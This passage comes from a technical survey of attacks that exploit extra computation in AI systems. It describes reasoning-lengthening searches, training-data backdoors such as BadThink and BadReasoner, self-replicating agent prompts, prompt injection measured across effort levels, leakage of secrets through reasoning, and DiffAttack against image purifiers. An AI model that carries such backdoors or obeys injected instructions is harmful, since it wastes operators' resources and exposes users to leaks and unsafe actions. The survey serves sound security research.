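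Scoring hesitation as well as length made the search much more effective. In one comparison on competition mathematics, a search for length alone found problems whose responses averaged 6,258 tokens, while one that gave 30% of the weight to hesitation words found problems whose responses averaged 18,315. Hesitation words may be a more direct sign that the model is stuck than total length, which is a noisy signal.

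An attacker can also run the search on a cheaper model. Problems found on Qwen3-14B, an open model, made o3's responses to elementary-school problems seven times as long and DeepSeek-R1's 3.6 times as long. The search's competition problems used an average of 99 input tokens to produce 25,419 output tokens, while AutoDoS, an earlier attack that expands the prompt, used 2,652 to produce 11,207. A filter for unusually long prompts would therefore miss the search's problems.

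The search deliberately breaks the problems, so many have no right answer, and the study measures success only by length. The attack therefore suits someone who sends their own requests to exhaust a service or run up the operator's bill. It would be less useful for secretly slowing another person's request, because that person would probably notice the question no longer made sense.

ThinkTrap (2025) and POT (2025) are also black-box searches. According to Wang and colleagues, ThinkTrap turns the choice of words into a search over a small set of continuous numbers, which needs no gradients from the model but tends to produce unreadable prompts. POT has another language model write and refine natural-sounding phrases that encourage long reasoning, so its prompts are easier to mistake for ordinary requests.

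### Irrelevant sentences

Adding one unrelated sentence to a mathematics problem can mislead a reasoning model. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would do this when added to any problem. Running the search on a reasoning model would have been slow and expensive, so they used DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model without extended reasoning. Their attack, CatAttack, found altered versions of 574 of the 1,618 problems V3 could normally solve that made it fail, and 114 of these versions also made DeepSeek-R1 fail.

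The researchers checked these problems by hand and found that only 60% kept the original meaning. From those, they extracted three sentences that did not depend on the problem: a piece of general advice, an irrelevant fact, and a question suggesting a wrong answer.

They then added the sentences to 225 new problems. When they counted a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about three problems to about ten. On its own, the suggestive question doubled the error rate, while the advice multiplied it by 1.7 and the irrelevant fact made no difference. The suggestive question, the most effective of the three, was not really irrelevant because it proposed an answer.

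Even when the answer stayed correct, the response was often longer. The table shows how often it exceeded a given multiple of its original length.

| Model | More than 1.5 times | More than twice | More than 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 42% | 33% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 16% | 5% |
| o1 | 26% | 10% | 1% |
| o3-mini | 17% | 6% | 3% |

Some of these increases would have happened anyway, since the same model can think for very different lengths on the same problem. Si and colleagues used the irrelevant fact as a baseline for their own attack and found that the fact lengthened average reasoning by 16% on the Llama version and 40% on the Qwen version. The attack is weak, but it takes almost no effort and anyone can carry it out.

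These sentences are short and look like part of the problem, so the model may be more likely to try to use them than the long passages that shortened thinking in Rodionov and colleagues' tests.

### Backdoors that lengthen thinking

An attacker who can poison the training data can produce much larger increases. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BadThink*, assumed that the attacker controls part of the data that someone else uses to fine-tune a model:

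1. They chose a trigger phrase that reads like an ordinary instruction but uses unusual vocabulary, so that users would rarely type it by accident.
2. They had a language model write and repeatedly improve a long passage that sounds like fluent, relevant reasoning but adds no logical steps.
3. In some of the training examples, they added the trigger to the question and put the passage before the correct reasoning.
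4. They fine-tuned the model on the mixture of altered and unaltered examples.

The resulting model mostly behaves normally until the trigger appears, and then writes padding before it reasons. The attack therefore seems to work more by delaying useful work than by disturbing the model's decision to stop. Poisoning 10% of the examples made the attack succeed every time on the two models tested at that level.

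The final answers stayed consistent, as the abstract says they did, only in the larger models. When the trigger was present, accuracy changed by between −8% and +5% in the two largest models, which have 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the longer of two padding lengths, accuracy on grade-school problems fell by 82% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 86% in a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller models apparently lose track of the problem after so much padding.

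Liu and colleagues also tried making the model repeat its correct reasoning up to 12 times. On grade-school problems, this made one model's reasoning 204 times as long. A program trained to recognise altered reasoning by its style was right 89% of the time on the repetitive text and 67% on the written padding, compared with 50% for guessing. The padding is harder to detect by style, but counting tokens would still reveal it.

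Other backdoors control how long the model thinks. In Yi and Fei's *BadReasoner* (2025), the attacker repeats the trigger more times to get more reasoning. Yi and Fei trained this behaviour using correct solutions to which another model had added a set number of redundant refinement steps. They report that the reasoning became several times longer while the answers stayed correct. An attacker could use this control to keep the added reasoning short enough to go unnoticed.

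*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes the most extreme kind of attack, which optimises a single embedding vector until the model reasons indefinitely. According to Wang and colleagues, the vector makes the model produce words such as "Wait" or "But" at the end of each reasoning step, where it might otherwise conclude. Such a vector rarely corresponds to text a user could type, so the attacker also implants a backdoor in an open model and releases it publicly. The attack therefore threatens people who download the altered model.

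### Loops that run through tools

An agent can also get stuck making tool calls, because it chooses after each one whether to make another. Each response may stop normally, well under the cap on a single request, while the task never finishes.

Token use in a long loop can also grow faster than the number of calls. If every call adds L tokens to the history and the agent rereads the whole history each time, it reads about L × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n calls. It reads 55L tokens over 10 calls and 5,050L over 100, about 92 times as many. Discounts for repeated text lower the bill but don't remove this pattern.

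*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a study of attacks on this loop, reports cost increases of up to 658 times. This is far above the increases from attacks on a single response, though the increase on most tasks is presumably much smaller.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes two more attacks on agents. LeechHijack inserts the attacker's own computing work into an agent's reasoning loop, using someone else's computing resources while the agent's output continues to look normal. CORBA spreads a prompt that copies itself from agent to agent, and the agents then keep triggering one another. The survey also warns that agents with control of a computer can start background programs that have no condition for ending, which could keep using the server after the model has stopped.

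### How slowing becomes failure

Zhang and colleagues distinguish overthinking, in which the model stays on its task and would eventually stop, from unbounded drift, in which normal stopping has broken down and the output loops or wanders. A model in unbounded drift runs until something external ends the response, usually the cap or a time limit. A low enough cap can also cut off overthinking.

A moderate slowdown can make a model far more likely to fail by reaching its token cap. Suppose the cap is 8,000 tokens and the model is equally likely to stop at every token. If it thinks for 1,000 tokens on average, the chance that it reaches the cap is (1 − 1/1,000)^8,000, or about 0.03%. If an attack raises the average to 5,000 tokens, the chance is about 20%. Real stopping probabilities vary from step to step, so these figures are only illustrative.

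The DNR Bench experiments show that most of o3-mini's failures came from hitting the token limit. At high effort, it answered two of the 150 prompts correctly within 1,000 tokens. Instructions on how to handle such questions raised that to five. With the same instructions and no token limit, it outperformed GPT-4o, which had answered 78% correctly within the limit.

Simple arithmetic can also use up a small token cap. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning averaged 6,066 tokens per problem on easy math questions. The prompt style that produced the shortest responses cut this to 2,235 tokens and lowered accuracy from 72% to 68%. In one case, o3-mini with a high reasoning budget wrote 2,400 tokens to find the largest of five numbers. The study describes a loop of self-doubt, in which a model keeps checking an answer that is already correct.

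A model can also fail to return an answer it has already found. In an example from *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 solved a simple word puzzle within a few hundred tokens, then rechecked it for more than 5,000 until the service timed out and returned nothing. Given the same puzzle together with similar ones, the model answered them all briefly. Grouping questions in batches of 15 cut DeepSeek-R1's average reasoning from 2,973 tokens per question to 689, perhaps because it had other questions to answer.

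Budget forcing would recover some of these answers. On a service that cuts off the output instead, raising the cap to avoid failures also lets an attacker make the model generate more tokens.

Excess thinking can also delay other users' requests. If attacks make a fraction p of responses k times as long, the service must generate 1 + p(k − 1) times as much text. At the 25-fold average increase that Wang and colleagues measured on DeepSeek-R1, attacks on 4% of requests would nearly double the total. A service without spare capacity would have to make people wait or turn some of them away.

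Zhang and colleagues cite the launch of DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a similar overload without an attack. They say that heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computation the model's reasoning would need saturated the available hardware and disrupted the service. Their source is a post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, so the evidence for the cause is weak.

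## Why more thinking can help on average and fail on particular inputs

Attacks that prolong thinking mainly make a model slower and more expensive to run. They would also be a security problem if unusually long thinking made the model easier to manipulate, and the OpenAI study of o1-preview and o1-mini found that long thinking and successful attacks often occur together. That finding bears on the claim that more thinking helps on each attacked input, which is much stronger than the claim that it helps on average.

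### Two meanings of robustness

Suppose an attacker has written n inputs, x₁ to xₙ. Let s(x, e) be the probability that the attack in input x succeeds when the operator requests effort e. The average attack success rate is then

S(e) = (1/n) Σ s(xᵢ, e)

More effort makes a model more robust on average if S(e) falls as e rises. It makes the model more robust input by input if s(x, e) falls or stays the same for every x. Robustness input by input guarantees robustness on average, but the reverse is not true, because S(e) can fall even if extra thinking helps the attack on a few inputs. An attacker who chooses the input can look for the one with the highest s(x, e), however low the average is.

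*Climbing the Hill* (2026) shows how more thinking can help on average and still fail on particular inputs. It tested a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, at three effort levels against prompt injections written by a language model trained for that purpose. In each cell, the first figure is the success rate for one attempt and the second is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

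| Requested effort | GitHub tasks | Everyday tasks | Shopping tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30.6% / 62.8% | 18.3% / 44.5% | 9.4% / 38.3% | 19.4% / 48.4% |
| Medium | 29.2% / 58.3% | 17.9% / 45.0% | 7.9% / 31.7% | 18.3% / 45.0% |
| High | 31.4% / 61.1% | 15.1% / 41.0% | 6.7% / 28.9% | 17.6% / 43.6% |

The overall attack success rate fell with each increase in effort, but the single-attempt rate on the GitHub tasks was highest at high effort, though that difference is small enough to be chance. On a second benchmark, more effort cut the single-attempt rate on tasks in the messaging app Slack from 63.1% to 51.4%, yet at least one of ten attempts still succeeded 91.4% of the time. The attack-writing model did not adapt to each effort level, so an attacker who practised against the high setting might do better than these figures suggest.

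### The longest 5% of cases

At each requested effort level, Zaremba and colleagues took the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning and compared their attack success rate with the rate at the median length. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5%. The researchers attribute these cases to nerd sniping and conclude that the benefit of more thinking does not hold "pointwise".

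The comparison uses different inputs at the same effort level, so it does not quite test the input-by-input premise, which is about the same input at different levels. It does show that a low average can include a group of cases where the model is much weaker, and that realised length helps identify them.

Suppose that at low effort, attacks succeed on 10% of 100 prompts. At high effort, 95 of the prompts get reasoning of ordinary length, and attacks on them succeed 4% of the time. The other five get very long reasoning, and attacks on them succeed 40% of the time. The average at high effort is (95 × 4% + 5 × 40%) / 100 = 5.8%, so the operator sees the attack success rate fall by almost half. But an attacker who can steer prompts into the group with very long reasoning succeeds 40% of the time, four times as often as at low effort. An attacker who manages this with only half of their prompts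 still succeeds 22% of the time.

How an attacker would do the steering depends on why the long cases fail. If long reasoning itself causes the failures, the attacker could add a decoy problem to any prompt. If the five prompts are hard or confusing, and this causes both the long reasoning and the failures, a decoy would not make an ordinary prompt fail. The attacker would have to write confusing prompts instead, which may also be possible.

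The failure could also cause the longer reasoning, because the model uses tokens to carry out an injected instruction or to debate whether to obey it.

### Evidence that hard inputs cause both

Models think longer about harder problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) measured difficulty by how often various models solved a problem, and found that harder problems got longer responses on every dataset. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) found the same in newer models, on questions about which choice in a long task would turn out better. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna used the most reasoning tokens on the group of questions they most often got wrong. Raising the effort from the lowest setting to the highest changed their accuracy by only −0.2 and +2.2 points, respectively. If long reasoning were causing the errors, accuracy should have fallen noticeably.

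Comparisons between models can mislead in a similar way. In *D-REX* (2025), a benchmark of deceptive reasoning, the models that reasoned longest were also the easiest to jailbreak. But within each model, the jailbreak rate showed no consistent trend across five groups of responses sorted by length. This suggests that something else about those models made them vulnerable.

Difficulty cannot be the only explanation, though, because length also predicts failure among answers to the same question. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, had ten models answer each mathematics or science question 16 times. They subtracted each question's average length and accuracy to isolate differences between attempts at the same question. For most models, shorter attempts were more often correct, especially on harder mathematics questions.

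They then looked for what made the long attempts worse. The best predictor was the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning. To test whether these dead ends caused the failures, they took incorrect attempts, cut them off just after a dead end, and had the model generate eight separate continuations. They compared these with continuations from the same point with the dead end deleted.

| Model | Dead end tested | Accuracy with the dead end kept | Accuracy with it deleted |
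|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% |

The model had already abandoned these lines of reasoning, but their text still lowered its chance of success. This suggests that the content of the extra reasoning causes more of the harm than its length does. An attacker who makes a model pursue false leads might therefore do more damage than one who makes it write padding.

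In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) also compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's answers at the median reasoning length and found similar accuracy in both halves. But in the longer half, a much larger share of the error came from inconsistency, meaning that the model gave different wrong answers on different attempts. Raising the requested effort slightly reduced this inconsistency. Extra tokens had opposite effects on consistency depending on whether the operator had asked for them or the model had run long by itself, much as in the OpenAI results.

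An attacker who can retry benefits when a model fails inconsistently on the same input. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time on average. If it always works on one input in ten and never on the others, repeating it on the same input gains nothing. If it works 10% of the time on every input, ten independent attempts on the same input will succeed at least once 65% of the time.

### Inverse scaling

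In the studies above, the researchers mostly observed how long models chose to think. A stronger test changes the length deliberately. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, a pattern they call inverse scaling. They tested nine models in two ways:

- In the controlled version, they asked for different amounts of reasoning, using prompts with a token budget or, for OpenAI's models, the built-in effort levels. Larger requests led to longer reasoning, but the relationship was loose.
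- In the natural version, they let each model decide how long to think, collected five answers per question and ranked them by length. This holds the question constant but does not control the length, so an answer may be long because it was already going wrong.

One task asked how many items the prompt had mentioned, such as an apple and an orange. The answer was always two, but the prompt also contained up to five irrelevant snippets of mathematics or code. With mathematical snippets, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew, in both versions of the test. With five snippets, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but only in the natural version. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and asking it to reason more improved its accuracy when the snippets were code.

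In their reasoning traces, models that failed considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

In the natural version of the logic puzzle test, longer answers were less accurate for all three models that the paper discusses in detail, and they often contained repeated second-guessing. In the controlled version, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again as the budget grew, while o3's changes were mostly within the margin of error. The lower accuracy of longer answers in the natural version is therefore probably due in part to attempts that ran long because they were failing.

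These results show that more reasoning can cause errors, but not how often it does. The researchers designed the tasks to reveal the problem and didn't find it on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The tasks also didn't involve an attacker, although anyone who can edit a web page could add irrelevant snippets like those in the counting task.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the natural version on four existing benchmarks. Without distracting text, longer answers were worse on two benchmarks and better on the other two. With misleading passages added, longer answers were worse on all four for every model tested. The passages also made the models use more tokens. This is probably the most relevant result for security, because it suggests that hostile text can make extra thinking harmful where it would otherwise help.

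*Does Thinking More always Help?* directly lengthened reasoning by forcing models to continue after they tried to stop. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. The study attributes much of the early gain to more varied answers, not better reasoning, and it covered only mid-sized models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions they had to answer from memory. More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy and often increased false answers, because the models attempted more questions and got many of the extra ones wrong.

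A model can reach the right answer partway through its reasoning and still finish with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Thinking Past the Answer* by cutting reasoning traces off after each step and making the model answer at that point. They call it harmful overthinking when a partial trace gives the correct answer but the full trace does not. Qwen3 did this on 22.1% of a set of graduate-level science questions and on 33.3% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition.

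These rates may be too high, since a model that often changes its answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes hit the right option by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in their tests with images, the problem was more common on questions without answer options (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the opposite of what luck should produce.

Stopping models early, once their answer had stayed the same for five steps, raised the average rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%. It probably also cut off some attempts that would have returned to the right answer.

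### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies repeats the longest-5% comparison on attacked inputs while controlling reasoning length. The closest is a small pilot by Zhao and colleagues for their chain-of-thought hijacking attack. The model s1-32B complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a placeholder, 51% at its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long reasoning. But in tests by Wu and colleagues on other models, increasing the forced reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens hardly changed how often the models refused harmful requests. The pilot's prompt wording may therefore have weakened refusals more than the added length did.

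A better experiment could use budget forcing as follows:

1. Run each attacked input many times at one effort level without intervening, and note which inputs usually lead to very long reasoning.
2. Run all the inputs again, using software to force either ordinary or very long reasoning. Choose the length at random for each run, so that it cannot depend on how hard the input is.
3. Record the number of tokens the model in fact used. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of bias in reasoning models, took this precaution because a requested budget controls length only indirectly.
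4. Compare attack success rates for the same input at the two lengths.

The explanations make different predictions, shown here with the numbers from the invented example.

| Inputs | Forced length | If long reasoning causes failure | If hard inputs cause both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 that usually run long | Ordinary | About 4% | About 40% |
| The 95 that usually run to ordinary length | Very long | About 40% | About 4% |

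Real results would probably fall in between. Forcing changes the content of the reasoning as well as its length, so the researchers should vary what fills the extra tokens, comparing a decoy problem, harmless padding and further checking of the rules. Feng and colleagues' results suggest these fillers would have different effects.

If the length of the thinking causes the failures, limiting it should reduce them. If hard inputs cause them, a limit would leave those inputs as vulnerable as before, and the operator would need a model that handles them better.

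### Reasoning the attacker can see

Whether more thinking helps also depends on what the attacker needs to succeed. Wu and colleagues tested this by scoring their open models' reasoning as well as their final answers, counting an attack as successful if malicious content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, even if the answer was safe. This criterion fits open models and commercial services that display their full reasoning.

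On this measure, more thinking made the models less robust in all three tests. On prompt injection, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell from about 90% with 100 reasoning tokens to under 20% with 16,000. It also leaked secret keys from its prompt much more often. On harmful requests, robustness fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

A model can correct a mistake in its reasoning before it gives a final answer, but it cannot take back a secret it has already shown. Any malicious content in the first 1,000 tokens is also in the first 2,000, so the chance that such content has appeared cannot fall as the reasoning gets longer.

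Wu and colleagues also derive a minimum for this chance. Let pᵢ be the probability that token i is malicious, given everything before it and given that no earlier token was malicious. The probability that L tokens contain nothing malicious is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_L), which has the same form as the chance that thinking runs past a given length. If every pᵢ is at least p, this product is at most (1 − p)^L. The chance of at least one malicious token is therefore at least

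1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, the minimum is about 1% at 100 tokens, 9.5% at 1,000 and 80% at 16,000.

The formula assumes that the risk per token never drops below p. That may be false, because a model that has decided to ignore an instruction might become less likely to repeat it. For example, if the risk started at 0.0001 and halved every 1,000 tokens, the total chance would never exceed about 13%. The results for R1-Qwen-14B also don't fit a constant risk. A risk high enough to cause failures on 10% of prompts within 100 tokens would cause failures on nearly every prompt within 16,000 tokens, yet the model still resisted some attacks.

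Wu and colleagues caution that lower robustness in the reasoning does not always mean practical harm, which depends on which of the three kinds of attack is used. With prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the final output, so malicious text in the reasoning matters less. With prompt extraction, any leak is a breach, because the attacker can copy the secret as soon as it appears. With harmful requests, the reasoning may contain dangerous instructions even when the model refuses in its answer. The steepest fall in robustness they report for R1-Qwen-14B is on prompt injection, so it is the least worrying in practice.

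Hiding the reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Wu and colleagues point to a red-teaming competition in which participants tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning. Each model did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Tool calls made while thinking

An injected instruction can do harm by making a model call a tool while it is still thinking, even if the model later rejects the instruction and gives a safe answer. This is true even if nobody can see the reasoning.

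Wu and colleagues tested this on open models that had no built-in tools. They told the models in the prompt that they could call tools while reasoning, then counted how often prompt injections led the models to write unsafe calls. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack at 100 reasoning tokens and about 87% of them at 8,000. If the risk per token were constant, this would mean about one unsafe call in every 57,000 tokens, a much lower rate than the one in 10,000 used above. An agent that reasons for millions of tokens could still write many unsafe calls. The calls were simulated, and Wu and colleagues say researchers need to repeat the test on commercial models with real tools.

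Evidence from agents with real tools is less clear. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) tested 19 models on long tasks in which the agent ran commands on a computer and met injected instructions in files and program output. An attack counted as successful only if it influenced what the agent did; merely quoting the instruction did not count. Models that took more steps on the same tasks when there was no attack were more vulnerable to attacks (correlation about 0.50). Across more than 21,000 runs, the correlation between run length and attack success within a single model was about zero.

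If each extra step carried its own risk, longer runs of the same model should have failed more often. But both correlations use run length, not the number of reasoning tokens, and an agent may meet the injected text only once, however long the run continues. Nguyen and colleagues say their results do not establish whether longer runs cause more failures, and they call for controlled experiments.

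## Attacks on the steps of an image purifier

Before reasoning models existed, computer vision researchers were testing defences that spend extra computation on each input. The best-studied is the diffusion purifier, which cleans an image in many small steps before a classifier labels it. Attackers then learned to target the cleaning, and the defence proved much weaker than its first tests suggested. Tests of reasoning models could be too optimistic for similar reasons, although a standard purifier takes the same number of steps on every input, unlike a reasoning model.

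### How diffusion purification works

An attacker can often make an image classifier give the wrong label by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed cleaning the image first with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

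1. Add random noise to the image. The noisy image is √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where x is the input, ε is the noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises.
2. Have the diffusion model remove the noise over many small steps.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The defender does not need to retrain the classifier or know what kind of attack to expect.

A perturbation aimed only at the classifier is a faint, precise pattern, and the noise mostly hides it. With the noise schedule in Lee and Kim's (2023) *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 100 noising steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. These experiments commonly limit attackers to changes of 8 colour levels out of 255, or about 0.06 on the same scale. Large features, such as the outline of a cat, survive the noise, and the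 diffusion model then fills in natural-looking fine detail, usually without the attacker's pattern.

Lee and Kim tested roughly this kind of attack. They ran the images through DiffPure but calculated the pixel changes as if DiffPure had returned each image unchanged. The classifier still labelled 81.45% of the images correctly.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never moves the population of attacked images further from the population of clean ones. The proof does not establish how close the two get at a given noise level, and too much noise hides the object as well as the attack. They also derived an upper limit on the distance between the cleaned image and the original, with two terms that grow with the noise and a third equal to the size of the attacker's change. The noise level is therefore a compromise between removing the attack and preserving the image, and the best level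 is usually fairly low.

Nie and colleagues also attacked the purifier and classifier together. They calculated gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards instead of storing every cleaning step. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that the system labels correctly under attack. DiffPure scored 70.64% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with the 8/255 limit. In their CIFAR-10 tests, it beat the best adversarially trained classifiers by up to 5.44 percentage points.

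### DiffAttack

To defeat the purifier, an attacker has to work out how a small change to the original pixels affects the label after cleaning. This means calculating gradients backwards through every step, which is difficult. The steps amount to thousands of network layers, over which gradients tend to vanish or explode. The memory needed to store the calculation grows in proportion to the number of steps. The purifier's noise is also random, so the gradient changes from run to run.

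Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, dealt with these problems as follows:

1. They add noise to the image and save a copy at each noise level. They then run the cleaning and save a copy at each level on the way back.
2. At levels spread across the process, they measure the distance between the two saved copies. The weighted average of these distances is the deviated-reconstruction loss.
3. They combine this with the usual classification loss, which measures how wrong the label is: L = L_class + λ · L_dev. The attacker tries to make L as large as possible.
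4. They calculate the gradient one segment at a time, starting from the last cleaning step. For each step, they rebuild the calculation from the saved image, pass the gradient back to the step before, and free the memory.
5. They average over several random runs, adjust the pixels within the limit and repeat. They keep working on images that the classifier already gets wrong, since one wrong label from a random system may be luck.

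Cleaning normally retraces the path of the noising. The added loss pushes the intermediate images off that path, so the final image is a poor reconstruction. It also supplies a signal partway through the chain, which helps when the gradient from the final label is unreliable. Kang and colleagues prove a link between a large deviation and errors in the diffusion model's estimate of what clean images look like. If the weight λ is too large, increasing the deviation takes priority over changing the label.

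The table shows robust accuracy under DiffAttack and under the strongest earlier attack in each comparison. The first five rows use DiffPure, and the last uses a purifier built on a different type of diffusion model.

| Images and classifier | Pixel limit | Accuracy with no attack | Earlier attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 46.88% |
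| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 4/255 | 89.02% | 82.81% | 71.88% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255 | 90.07% | 71.29% | 45.31% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 28.13% |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 4/255 | 73.63% | 43.18% | 32.81% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, other purifier | 8/255 | 87.50% | 75.00% | 54.69% |

The best defences that don't use diffusion models reached about 65% on the test in the first row, so DiffPure went from being ahead of them to being well behind them.

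Kang and colleagues also varied the diffusion length, the number of noising steps and of cleaning steps that undo them. Accuracy on unaltered images fell as the length grew, because more noise destroys more of the picture. Under attack, accuracy was highest at a moderate length, because attackers could easily calculate gradients through a short process and a long one lost too much of the image.

Applying the deviated-reconstruction loss to steps spread evenly over the whole purification process lowered robust accuracy more than applying it to the same number of steps at the beginning or end.

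### Whether more computation helped

DiffPure is one of a larger group of defences that do extra work on each input. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of these defences with attacks designed for each one. The table shows six of the nine, all tested on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit. "Cost" is the time to label an image, relative to using the classifier alone.

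| What the defence does to each input | Cost | Robust accuracy in the original paper | Robust accuracy on re-testing | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes it through a layer defined by a differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Alters it to raise the classifier's confidence in its first guess | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Alters it until a detector rates it as less likely to be an attack | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
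| Adds noise and removes it, ten times over | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Alters it to restore patterns typical of natural images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Alters it until the classifier treats two distorted versions alike | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Every original paper had overestimated its defence, and four of the nine defences made the underlying classifier less robust. Extra computation did not predict robustness, since the defence that used the most had the lowest robust accuracy. The 176× defence, a close relative of DiffPure, gave real protection to a classifier that had none, but an adversarially trained classifier would have been more robust with a fraction of the computation.

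To break the 518× defence, Croce and colleagues averaged gradients over the intermediate images it produced, which steered all those images towards the wrong label. DiffAttack, published a year later, also targets the intermediate images.

Lee and Kim re-tested DiffPure. They suspected that the adjoint method gave poor gradients because it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver, so they calculated gradients directly through a shortened version of the purifier that removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Robust accuracy fell to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% with the adjoint method. The robust accuracy of another purifier, which steers its output to stay close to the input, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. Without the steering it would have been higher, at 38.44%, presumably because staying close to the input also preserves the attack.

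They then varied three things that DiffAttack's experiments had not separated:

- **Amount of noise.** Robust accuracy rose until about 200 noising steps and then declined, while accuracy on unaltered images fell throughout.
- **Number of cleaning steps.** Removing the same noise in more steps could improve robustness, especially when the purifier added fresh random noise between steps.
- **Number of rounds.** Repeating the whole process raised robust accuracy and lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

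*ADBM* (2024) measured how the number of cleaning steps affects DiffPure's robustness, using full gradients and more random runs. With a version that adds no fresh noise between steps, robust accuracy stayed between 41.0% and 42.2% whether the purifier took 1 step or 100. With fresh noise, it rose from 31.25% at 5 steps to 45.83% at 100, but accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 68.75% to 90.49%. Much of the gain in robust accuracy therefore came from better image quality, and extra steps alone gave little protection.

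Lee and Kim used their findings to build a better purifier, which runs eight rounds with gradually increasing noise. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.82%, below the 66.01% of a comparable adversarially trained classifier, though on ImageNet it did slightly better than the adversarially trained classifiers they tested. Putting a purifier in front of a robust classifier cut the classifier's robust accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24% with 100 noising steps and to 52.97% with 200. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, point out that Lee and Kim tested their improved purifier only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, so an attack designed for the new version would probably do better.

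### Newer attacks and replies

Random noise makes purifiers hard to test, because the same attacked image may get the wrong label on one run and the right one on the next. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) argue that counting an image as broken at its first wrong label exaggerates an attack's strength. They ran DiffAttack on 510 CIFAR-10 images, purified each attacked image 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% that Kang and colleagues had reported.

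Du and colleagues then attacked DiffPure using exact gradients and only the ordinary classification loss, which reduced its robust accuracy to 42.75%. They think DiffAttack's added loss makes the attack weaker, though they also fixed problems in earlier code, so the loss may not explain the whole difference. If they are right, DiffAttack's lasting contribution is its segment-by-segment gradient calculation, which their own method resembles.

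They also attacked a purifier that takes 1,500 cleaning steps with an older type of generative model. Its robust accuracy was 49.80% when the attack used approximate gradients but 6.08% when it used exact gradients, so the long chain of steps had mainly made the purifier hard to test.

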